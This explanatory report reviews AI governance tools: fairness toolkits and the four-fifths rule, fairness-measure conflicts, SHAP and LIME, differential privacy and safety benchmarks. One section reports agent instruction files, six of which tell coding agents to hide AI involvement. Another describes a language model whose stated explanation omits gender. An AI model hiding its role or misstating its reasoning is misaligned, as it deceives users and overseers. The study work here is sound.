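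In Chile, for example, the social security regulator, SUSESO, was automating the processing of medical claims, according to the Digital Government Hub. The government had a standard template for inviting companies to bid on AI contracts. Officials were unsure how to weigh a vendor's price against newer criteria such as discriminatory impact, according to the World Privacy Forum, the research group where Kaye is deputy director. Suppose one bid costs a fifth less than another but wrongly rejects more of the claims made by women. A template that lists both criteria without explaining how to weigh them would not help officials choose between the two bids.

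Tools can also improve with use. Canada's Mounted Police and its departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans have completed the country's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the assessment's designers have repeatedly re-evaluated it and updated its criteria, so a reviewer who read only the first version would be criticising a tool that departments no longer use.

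### What reading a toolkit cannot show

A review of documents cannot establish whether anyone follows them. Wong and colleagues wanted toolkits that people used, but they had to guess which ones those were from search rankings, practitioners' recommendations, GitHub activity and one author's knowledge of the industry. A team with an experienced user researcher might consult blind applicants very well even if its toolkit has no advice on the subject, and another team might never open the excellent toolkit it downloaded.

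Reading a toolkit also cannot show whether it works. Of the 226 tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed, only 82 (36%) came with evidence that their makers had tested them for usability or effectiveness. A hypothetical case study counted as a test, which is how the creators of model cards tested theirs, so the number of tools with evidence from a real workplace must be smaller than 82. But the count missed any tests that other researchers published later, and an untested tool may still be useful.

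Some problems appear only when practitioners try to fit a toolkit into their work. According to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits in 2021 and interviewed and surveyed practitioners about what they needed. Thirunahari's *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, a set of slides on Lee and Singh's paper, lists the gaps they found: compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, and inadequate documentation and support. A toolkit that contains the right fairness measure therefore doesn't help a team whose software cannot run it.

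### Instructions for AI coding agents

Developers now write some of their expectations into instruction files, kept alongside their code, for AI coding agents, which write and change software with varying amounts of supervision. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) studied 40,079 of these files, collected from 8,893 public GitHub projects as of August 2026. The researchers used two language models to compare each file with Australia's eight voluntary AI principles, and counted a file if either model flagged a relevant statement. People also read 1,055 of the files. Judging by these checks, about 85% of the files the models flagged were relevant, and the models flagged about 89% of all the relevant files.

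Statements that matched a principle appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Accountability was the most common subject, in 20.6% of files, followed by transparency (16.0%), privacy and security (15.1%), and reliability and safety (14.4%). Only 5.6% of files mentioned fairness. Very few files dealt with people's ability to challenge a decision (1.2%), human-centred values (1.2%) or the wellbeing of people, society and the environment (0.6%).

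Gao and colleagues then analysed 702 excerpts by hand. Most set quite concrete rules for agents, such as asking before deleting anything, keeping passwords out of logs, and leaving tests intact even when the code failed them. One project limited agents to ten proposed changes a day so that human reviewers could keep up. These rules show that developers can turn some principles into instructions, which counts against Munn's charge that AI principles are meaningless. But the researchers matched the content of each rule to a principle and did not ask why the developer had written it. Programmers had good reasons to protect passwords long before anyone published AI principles, so the 39.4% figure does not measure the influence of those principles.

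Developers, project maintainers or community members appeared in 57% of the excerpts, and end users or society in only 20%. The public's share across all the files is probably smaller, because Gao and colleagues analysed similar numbers of excerpts for each principle, which gave rare principles as much weight as common ones. Society and the environment appeared almost entirely under wellbeing, the rarest principle, while 77% of the excerpts on accountability, the most common, mentioned developers.

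This narrows what the principles mean, though some of it is to be expected because the files are instructions for an agent working on a project. Accountability usually meant that the agent needed a developer's permission. Of the 95 files analysed for accountability, 57 required approval before the agent acted, and only 15 required a person to review what it had produced. Transparency usually meant reporting to the developer. Fifteen of the files analysed for transparency dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, and six of these instructed the agent to remove any sign of AI involvement.

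Fairness was the exception, with 63% of its excerpts mentioning end users. These excerpts were about translating text, helping people with disabilities and writing for non-experts, and none of the 93 files concerned discrimination or bias. An agent building a recruitment website under such instructions might make the application form work with a screen reader, which would help blind applicants, but it would have no instruction to check whether the program screening the applications rejected them more often.

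Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey these files. Nearly all the rules are in ordinary prose, and an agent may fail to follow them or may read other text that overrides them. Developers can also use permission settings and automatic checks to block an action, such as opening a file of passwords. Only 1.4% of the files with a statement matching a principle were of these more technical kinds, although the models may have missed some constraints written as code.

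## Tests of fairness measures

Fairness software usually works from a table with one row for each person. The impact ratio needs only two columns, the system's decision and the person's group. Other measures also need a column for what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid, so that the software can count the system's mistakes in each group.

Fairness measures are simple to calculate, and the software rarely gets them wrong. It is harder to know whether a bad result means the system has harmed anyone or broken a law, and whether a good result means it hasn't. The impact ratio is a good measure to examine first, because American regulators have used it since the 1970s and many toolkits have copied their threshold of 0.8.

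### The four-fifths rule in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can break this law unintentionally, by using a requirement that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another and has too little to do with the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The claimant must first show that a particular practice caused the unequal results. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the claimant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

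Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. A ratio of selection rates cannot show whether a device meets that standard, but it can help an investigator decide whether to examine the device.

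Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. Some of its drafters wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have carried one out. One camp favoured a threshold of 70% and another 90%, so they settled on 80%. This account is anecdotal, and Watkins and Chen found no official justification for the number. Federal agencies included the rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, when the EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to choose among them.

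Under the EEOC's guidelines, federal agencies compare each group with whichever group the employer selects most often. They generally see evidence of "adverse impact" if a group's selection rate is below 80%, or four-fifths, of that top rate. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers first issued in 1979, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and not a legal definition. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and Watkins and Chen cite a recent case in which satisfying the four-fifths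 rule was not enough to defend an employer.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its guidance on disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, relies on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. It argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its own part of the guidelines. It projected a final decision in November 2026, but had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. An employer whose screening program has a ratio of 0.6 therefore has less reason to fear federal enforcement, but a rejected applicant can still sue.

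### From rule of thumb to software

In 2015 a group of computer scientists published a formula based on the four-fifths rule. By their definition, a dataset "has disparate impact" if the selection rate for the minority group, divided by the rate for the majority group, is 0.8 or less. Watkins and Chen describe how this differs from the regulators' rule. The formula made the ratio the definition of disparate impact, whereas regulators had used it as one piece of evidence. It also extended a rule about jobs to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, and changed the comparison group from the one with the highest rate to the majority.

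That last change can reverse the result. Suppose a program selects 30% of the majority and 40% of a minority. Under the federal rule, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is evidence of adverse impact against the majority. Under the 2015 formula, it is 40/30, or 1.33, which does not indicate adverse impact.

The result also depends on which outcome the software counts. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer disqualifies anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people. The shares who remain eligible are 90% and 96%, so software that only divides selection rates would calculate an impact ratio of 0.94 and pass the policy. But the employer disqualifies Hispanic people at two and a half times the rate for white people. The agencies wrote that they would treat this as adverse impact, because the figures came from a large national sample and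 the difference was big enough to matter in practice.

An earlier version of the paper, by Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), looked at seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. Users had downloaded the four open-source toolkits more than 600,000 times in total. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, even for measures such as false positive rates, which the federal rule does not cover. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the equivalent range in a tutorial on medical spending. Only Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and, finding none, had taken 80% from IBM's toolkit.

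Some toolkits also change a model or its data until the ratio improves. The screening program from the first section selected 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 200 women (18%), for a ratio of 0.6. An employer could raise this to 0.8 by rejecting 15 more men, which would lower the men's selection rate to 22.5%. The program would then pass, even though no more women would get interviews.

Some fairness software can calculate a lower cut-off score for the employer to use for women, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. An engineer who follows the software could therefore meet a threshold taken from discrimination law and still break that law. A safer approach is to find out which question or score causes the difference and whether the job requires what it measures.

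### When the ratio and the statistics disagree

Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, so the program fails the four-fifths rule. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by the standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance. The program selected 88 of the 200 applicants, or 44%, so the calculation is:

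z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.7

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. A program that treated men and women alike would produce a gap this large in either direction about 9% of the time, so this result is not significant.

Suppose another program screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women. The ratio is 0.84, so this program passes. But z is about 11, so the difference is virtually certain not to be due to chance. This program selected 800 fewer women than men, whereas the one that failed selected 12 fewer.

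The rule is even less reliable when the selection rate is low. If a program selects each applicant with 20% probability and each group has 100 applicants, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about four times in ten.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, agencies may disregard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 if it is based on small numbers, and may act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from this result alone, although they might if the pattern continued for years. A toolkit that copies only the 0.8 threshold leaves out these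 exceptions.

Replacing the ratio with a significance test would create other problems. If the first program really favours men by 50% to 38%, a test with 100 people in each group will miss the difference about six times in ten. With very large groups, a test can detect differences too small to matter much. For example, selection rates of 50% and 49% among 100,000 men and 100,000 women give a z of about 4.5. Someone examining the program needs the ratio, the test result and the number of people affected.

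The result also depends on which stage of the hiring process the employer measures. Suppose a program passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women to interviewers, who then hire 20 of each. The overall ratio is 1, although the program rejected 60 women and only 40 men. Under the guidelines, agencies look at the whole process first and usually don't examine the individual steps if the overall result is balanced. But in 1982 the Supreme Court held, in *Connecticut v. Teal*, that a balanced final result does not excuse an unjustified test that excluded people at an earlier stage. In the example, the women whom the program rejected did not benefit when the interviewers hired a higher share of the remaining women than of the remaining men.

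### Combinations of groups

A system can also look equal by sex and equal by race while treating people very unequally. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

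The program selects half the men, half the women, half the white applicants and half the Black applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1. But it selects white women and Black men at two thirds the rate of white men and Black women, and the difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.8). Computer scientists call this "fairness gerrymandering". Kaye and Dixon warn that correcting for a few chosen groups can worsen outcomes for groups that nobody considered.

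The federal agencies decided in 1979 that employers did not have to compare such subgroups. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a combination of the two. That may often be right, because the pattern in the table is unusual, but it is an assumption. The assumption is riskier for machine learning models, which can weight a feature differently depending on other features. New York City's bias audit law does require ratios for combinations of sex and race.

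Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and two categories of disability make 60 subgroups. An employer with 1,000 applicants would average about 17 people per subgroup, with far fewer in some. If it tested every subgroup at the usual 5% level, it should expect about three false alarms even from a program with no bias. It could combine several years of data or start with the subgroups it has other reasons to worry about, such as complaints.

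### Why fairness measures conflict

So far the comparisons have used only selection rates. A bank might care more about mistakes. Suppose it uses a program to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone the program flags. Four numbers describe the program's performance for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of applicants who would default.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
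- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the program fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of good borrowers whom the program wrongly flags.

Any three of these numbers determine the fourth. In a group of N people, Np would default, and the program catches Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two expressions gives the number of good borrowers whom the program flags. Dividing this by N(1 − p), the total number of good borrowers, gives the false positive rate:

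FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups, and each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 would default. The program flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 good borrowers, or 20%. In group B, 200 would default. The program flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 good borrowers, or 5%.

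| What someone might compare | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants who would default | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Defaulters the program misses | 20% | 20% | Equal |
| Good borrowers the bank refuses | 20% | 5% | Four times as high for A |
| Applicants the bank accepts | 50% | 80% | Impact ratio of 0.63 |

The bank could truthfully say that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but it would still be four times as likely to refuse a good borrower from group A as one from group B. Suppose the bank flagged more people in group B until the false positive rate there was also 20%, while still missing the same share of defaulters. It would refuse 160 good borrowers along with the 160 defaulters, so a flag would be correct only half the time in group B, compared with 80% in group A.

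Much of the argument over COMPAS, the program that scores criminal defendants, was about this conflict. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated as higher risk about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with about 23% of white defendants who did not. The company that made it replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula above the following year. It shows that both sides could be right about the numbers, but it does not determine which number should matter to a court.

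The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and is mild if the base rates are close. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the same program would have false positive rates of 20% and about 16%, a difference that many people might accept.

The base rates may also be wrong. Records of reoffending usually count arrests, so a group that the police watch more closely will seem to reoffend more often. An employer that trains a program on managers' ratings has a similar problem if the managers underrated women. The formula holds for whatever outcome the organisation recorded, so a program can perform equally well for two groups according to records that are unfair to one of them.

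### The demographic data that the measures need

All of these calculations require knowing which group each person belongs to. Under the Uniform Guidelines, American employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has no such records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer that its procedures had an adverse impact. The guidelines do not cover discrimination by age or disability, so they give employers no similar reason to record either.

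An organisation without these records might estimate people's race from their names and addresses, but the errors tend to hide discrimination. If the estimates put 20 of the 100 people in each group into the wrong one, and the errors were unrelated to who was selected, the program that selected 50% of one group and 38% of the other would appear to have selected about 47.6% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 38%) and 40.4% (0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50%). The ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.85, and the program would pass because of the errors.

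Asking people directly gives better data, but that data can be misused, as the Indian experts warned about caste. One compromise is for an independent body to hold the data and give the employer only the totals for each group. This keeps individual answers from the hiring manager, but applicants still have to trust the independent body.

EU data protection law gives special protection to data about matters such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to data about sex or age. As an exception, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why they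 needed it.

The exception the EU adopted in 2024 covered only developers, although the deployer, such as an employer, usually deals with the applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. The exception lets an organisation use sensitive data, but applicants do not have to supply it.

US federal policy has moved towards collecting less demographic data. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had used the figures to favour some groups over others, and that investigators could still subpoena data when they needed it. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the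 change, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and that it would make discrimination harder to prove.

The reports counted existing employees by type of job, so nobody could have calculated a hiring program's impact ratio from them. Investigators used them to decide which companies to look at first, and subpoenaing a company's data is hard without some reason to suspect the company. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may still require employers to collect the data.

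### The World Privacy Forum's review

Governments have also included questionable measures in their own toolkits. In 2023 Kaye and Dixon reported for the World Privacy Forum that more than 38% of the 18 government tools they reviewed, or seven, mentioned, recommended or used at least one problematic method. The methods were the four-fifths rule outside its proper context and the explanation methods SHAP and LIME. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that three tools referred to the four-fifths rule and six to SHAP or LIME, so at least two referred to both.

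The finding is weaker than Andrews's phrase "critical flaws" suggests, because a tool could count towards the 38% just by mentioning one of the methods. For example, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's method for assessing fairness mentioned Aequitas, but Kaye told Andrews that the researchers did not know how much the reference mattered in practice. The review also did not test whether any of the seven tools had led a government to a wrong decision.

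The evidence about another Singaporean tool, the government's AI Verify software for testing AI, is stronger. In *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye told Hendrix (2024) that the software had at some point incorporated IBM's "disparate impact remover", an algorithm based on the 80% rule, which was an American compromise of 1972.

Published counts for the OECD's catalogue of tools also differ. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 entries that used or mentioned one of the methods, while Andrews gives 15. Karine Perset of the OECD agreed with the review's concerns and said the organisation could not vet every tool and did not endorse those it listed. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with the tools.

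Kaye and Dixon found a more careful approach in Chile. Its 2022 requirements for buying AI call for the public body, rather than the vendor, to choose a suitable fairness measure and to evaluate the measure as well as the system. This makes it harder for a vendor to choose whichever measure its product passes. But officials need enough expertise to make the choice, and because of the formula above, any choice could leave some groups worse off by another measure.

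### The case for a crude measure

The agencies that wrote the Uniform Guidelines knew the four-fifths rule was crude, but they defended it because anyone can calculate a ratio and because a significance test often misses a large, real difference when an employer hires few people. A low ratio gave them a reason to ask for more information but did not settle whether the employer had discriminated. In 2023, Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, similarly called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start.

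The rule is defensible as a first step. A doctor may use a cheap test that produces many false alarms if a better test follows, and an employer can likewise treat a ratio of 0.76 as a reason to examine the questions in its screening program. The ratio can also reveal a difference that nobody had noticed, since each rejected applicant sees only one decision. Watkins and Chen go too far when they call the software's version of the measure largely irrelevant to a legal finding, because unequal selection rates often prompt an investigation.

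But the defence depends on someone doing the second step. The EEOC could demand evidence that a test was related to the job, but a software library cannot make the company using it provide any. The original reasons for keeping the check so simple are also weaker now. California's enforcement staff could not run statistical tests in 1972, but a program that calculates a ratio can also calculate z and compare subgroups with almost no extra computation. Screening programs often process thousands of applicants, and the agencies recommended a significance test in such cases.

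A low ratio is also more informative than a high one. An employer that treats 0.8 as a target could select 5,000 of 10,000 men and only 4,000 of 10,000 women and still pass. The agencies addressed this misreading in 1979, when they answered no to the question of whether the guidelines would "tolerate up to 20% discrimination".

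## Tests of explanation, privacy and safety tools

A low impact ratio can alert an employer that its screening program selects too few women, but it doesn't identify which inputs are responsible. To find out, practitioners often use an explanation method, which divides a single output, such as one applicant's score, among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

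### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP starts from the model's average output and explains why one person's output differs from it.

1. Begin with no information about the person, so that the expected output is the average.
2. Reveal the person's inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, because the effect of an input depends on which others came before it.
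4. Average the changes for each input. This average is the input's credit.

The credits always add up to the difference between the person's output and the average. In symbols, the credit for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the inputs in S. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible sets, so most software estimates the sum from a sample of them.

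The model still needs a value for every input, including those not yet revealed. Of the two common ways to fill these in, the marginal version draws values at random from other people's records, while the conditional version draws them only from the records of people who match the inputs revealed so far.

An example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this choice matters. A model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs input 1 and ignores input 2, but in the data input 2 is always a copy of input 1. For a person whose inputs are both 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between the inputs.

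| Inputs revealed | Expected output, marginal version | Expected output, conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, revealing input 2 never changes the expected output, so input 1 gets all 0.5 of the credit and input 2 gets none. In the conditional version, whichever input is revealed first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.25.

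Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version, because changing input 2 would not change the output. But input 2 could be the applicant's sex, and input 1 a hobby that only men in the data list on their CVs. The marginal version would then give sex no credit. That correctly describes the program's formula, but the program still selects only men. The conditional version gives sex half the credit, which would alert an investigator to the problem but might mislead an engineer into thinking that deleting the sex column would solve it.

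Both versions also have practical problems. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the conditional version needs another model of how the inputs relate, and the marginal version tests the original model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. In the example, it tests the model on people whose two inputs differ, and no such people exist. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the versions agree only if the inputs are independent, which is rare in records about people. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes an explanation also states the assumptions behind it.

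### LIME, and explanations that mislead

LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, creates many slightly altered copies of a person's record and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula describes how the output responds to small changes in this person's record, whereas SHAP explains why the output for this person differs from the average output. The two methods can therefore rank the inputs differently even when neither has a bug. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5.

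Explanations can also depend on how the data were prepared. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Depending on the bands, SHAP's estimate of age's contribution to the prediction changed by a large amount for 45% to 94% of the 120 people tested, even though the model still put them in the same income group. "Large" meant bigger than 95% of the changes from rerunning SHAP. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from run to run, so in most conditions the effect of the bands was no larger than LIME's ordinary variation.

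The explanations still have some value, because the ranking of the inputs hardly changed. A statement that age was among the three most important inputs would usually have remained true. Patel also points out that the model received different ages, so SHAP had something different to explain. The study covered one model and one dataset, but it gives reason to distrust precise claims, such as that an applicant's age lowered their score by exactly four points.

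A developer can also manipulate an explanation. Huang and Hooker's 2025 research on insurance pricing did this with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction varies with one input. To draw such a plot for age, the software puts each age into every customer's record, which creates impossible customers such as 18-year-olds with decades of driving experience. The researchers altered a model's behaviour mainly for these unrealistic customers. This made the model look neutral on age in the plot, though its predictions for real customers barely changed. Patel cites earlier work that exploited the same weakness to hide biased models from the explanation tools SHAP and LIME.

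Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations may be wrong too. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that read that Helen had done badly on the maths questions in a job interview and John had done well, and had to choose who was good at maths. It chose John. Its answer depended partly on gender, but it gave gender no importance when it rated the factors behind the answer. In another case, a model correctly identified the two paragraphs out of ten that its answer depended on. These cases do not show how often such explanations are accurate.

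Even a technically sound explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of SHAP with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with an explanation from one of the versions or with none. Across 3,735 reviews, no version reliably made decisions more accurate, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. With three of the versions, the odds that a reviewer reported greater confidence were about 50% higher. The usual technical scores for explanations did not predict which ones reviewers would find clear. These results fit Kaye and Dixon's warning that governance tools can create a false sense of confidence.

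SHAP and LIME are most useful for finding mistakes in a model. Suppose SHAP shows that a program for detecting past heart attacks relies heavily on whether someone has had a chest scan. An engineer might realise that doctors order such scans for people they already know to be ill. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) removed the scan input and an earlier diagnosis of heart disease from the data for ten models. Every model's accuracy score fell by about 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

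The same study suggests using a model simple enough to read directly instead of relying on explanation methods. One such model scored 0.843, while the best of the others scored 0.844. Though readable, the model was still unfair, detecting 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers had to measure this gap before they could edit the model to narrow it.

A practitioner who uses SHAP needs to record the version and comparison data used, run it more than once, and change the supposedly important input to see whether the output changes. Huang and Hooker also recommend checking the model's outputs for real groups of customers. Even with these checks, a rejected applicant has no remedy unless someone has the authority to reconsider the decision.

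### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, the mathematical limit on what a computation reveals about one person, works by adding randomness, as does an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes will therefore say yes 75% of the time, and the others will say yes 25% of the time. If 40% of a large group say yes, the researcher can estimate that the true share is 30% (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4), but cannot be sure of any individual's true answer.

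Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the general definition in 2006. A computation satisfies it if, for every possible set of results and any one person:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. In the survey, someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so epsilon is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3).

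Epsilon is easier to judge as a limit on how much an observer's certainty can change. Suppose someone wants to know whether your record was in the training data for a medical model. Seeing the model can multiply their odds by at most e^ε. If they start with even odds, their certainty can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 0.1% |
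|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

Two developers could both truthfully advertise differential privacy but offer very different guarantees, one with an epsilon of 1 and the other with an epsilon of 8. Epsilon limits how much an observer can learn about a person, even if the observer knows everybody else's data. Real attackers usually know and learn much less than this limit allows. Still, an epsilon of 8 hardly rules out an attacker becoming 99.97% certain that a person's data was included, so the developer needs other evidence of safety, such as the results of attempted attacks.

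This is still a stronger kind of protection than removing names, because it doesn't depend on guessing what else an attacker knows. But software such as Opacus cannot make several of the necessary decisions:

- How small epsilon should be. More noise gives more privacy and less accuracy, and the loss is usually worst for small groups. Noise that changes a count by about ten hardly matters in a city with 5,000 cases of a disease, but it could hide all three cases in a village.
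- What counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers a single message and someone wrote 100 of them, the guarantee for that person may be up to 100 times weaker in terms of epsilon.
- How many results to release. Epsilons add up in the simplest accounting, so two releases at 1 can amount to 2, which raises the ceiling from 73% to 88%.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model from 2025, illustrates the second decision and the loss of accuracy. Google trained it with an epsilon of at most 2 and a tiny allowed chance that this limit would fail. The guarantee covered passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) rather than people, so a private fact that appeared in many passages could still leak. Google found no detectable memorisation of the training text, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

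### Privacy harms outside the guarantee

Differential privacy deals with what a result reveals about a person because their data went into it. Many complaints about privacy concern something else.

- **Inference from general patterns.** A study might find that people who buy certain products are likely to be pregnant. A shop can then guess that a customer is pregnant even if she was never in the study. Differential privacy deliberately preserves such patterns, since they are what the researchers wanted to learn, and this is also why it could not have protected the Havasupai Tribe.
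- **Collection without consent.** A company can copy people's photographs or medical forum posts without asking and then train on them with a very small epsilon.
- **Surveillance as a purpose.** A facial recognition system with perfectly private training data can still identify everyone who walks past the camera.
- **Leaks of the original records.** Unless people's own devices add the noise, the organisation still holds the exact data, and a thief or an employee could take it.
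- **Use of the finished system.** The guarantee for the training data does not cover what a patient later types into the chatbot.

The practitioner therefore has to ask whether the organisation should collect the data or build the system at all. Otherwise, a city could respond to residents who object to cameras by citing a low epsilon, which does not address whether the cameras should be there. If the organisation goes ahead, it also needs to secure the data, set deletion dates, limit later uses and let people correct their records.

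### What a safety average leaves out

Developers commonly test a language model's safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Even a chatbot with a score of 99.9% can do a lot of harm when many people use it. If it gives a dangerous answer in 0.1% of conversations, it will give 10,000 dangerous answers over 10 million conversations.

A benchmark might miss rare dangerous answers entirely. If each prompt had a 0.1% chance of a dangerous answer, a test of 500 prompts would find none about 61% of the time (0.999^500). A test with no failures in 500 prompts would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.6%, which allows up to 60,000 dangerous answers in 10 million conversations. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and below one in a million would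 take about 3 million. These calculations assume that the prompts resemble a random sample of real conversations.

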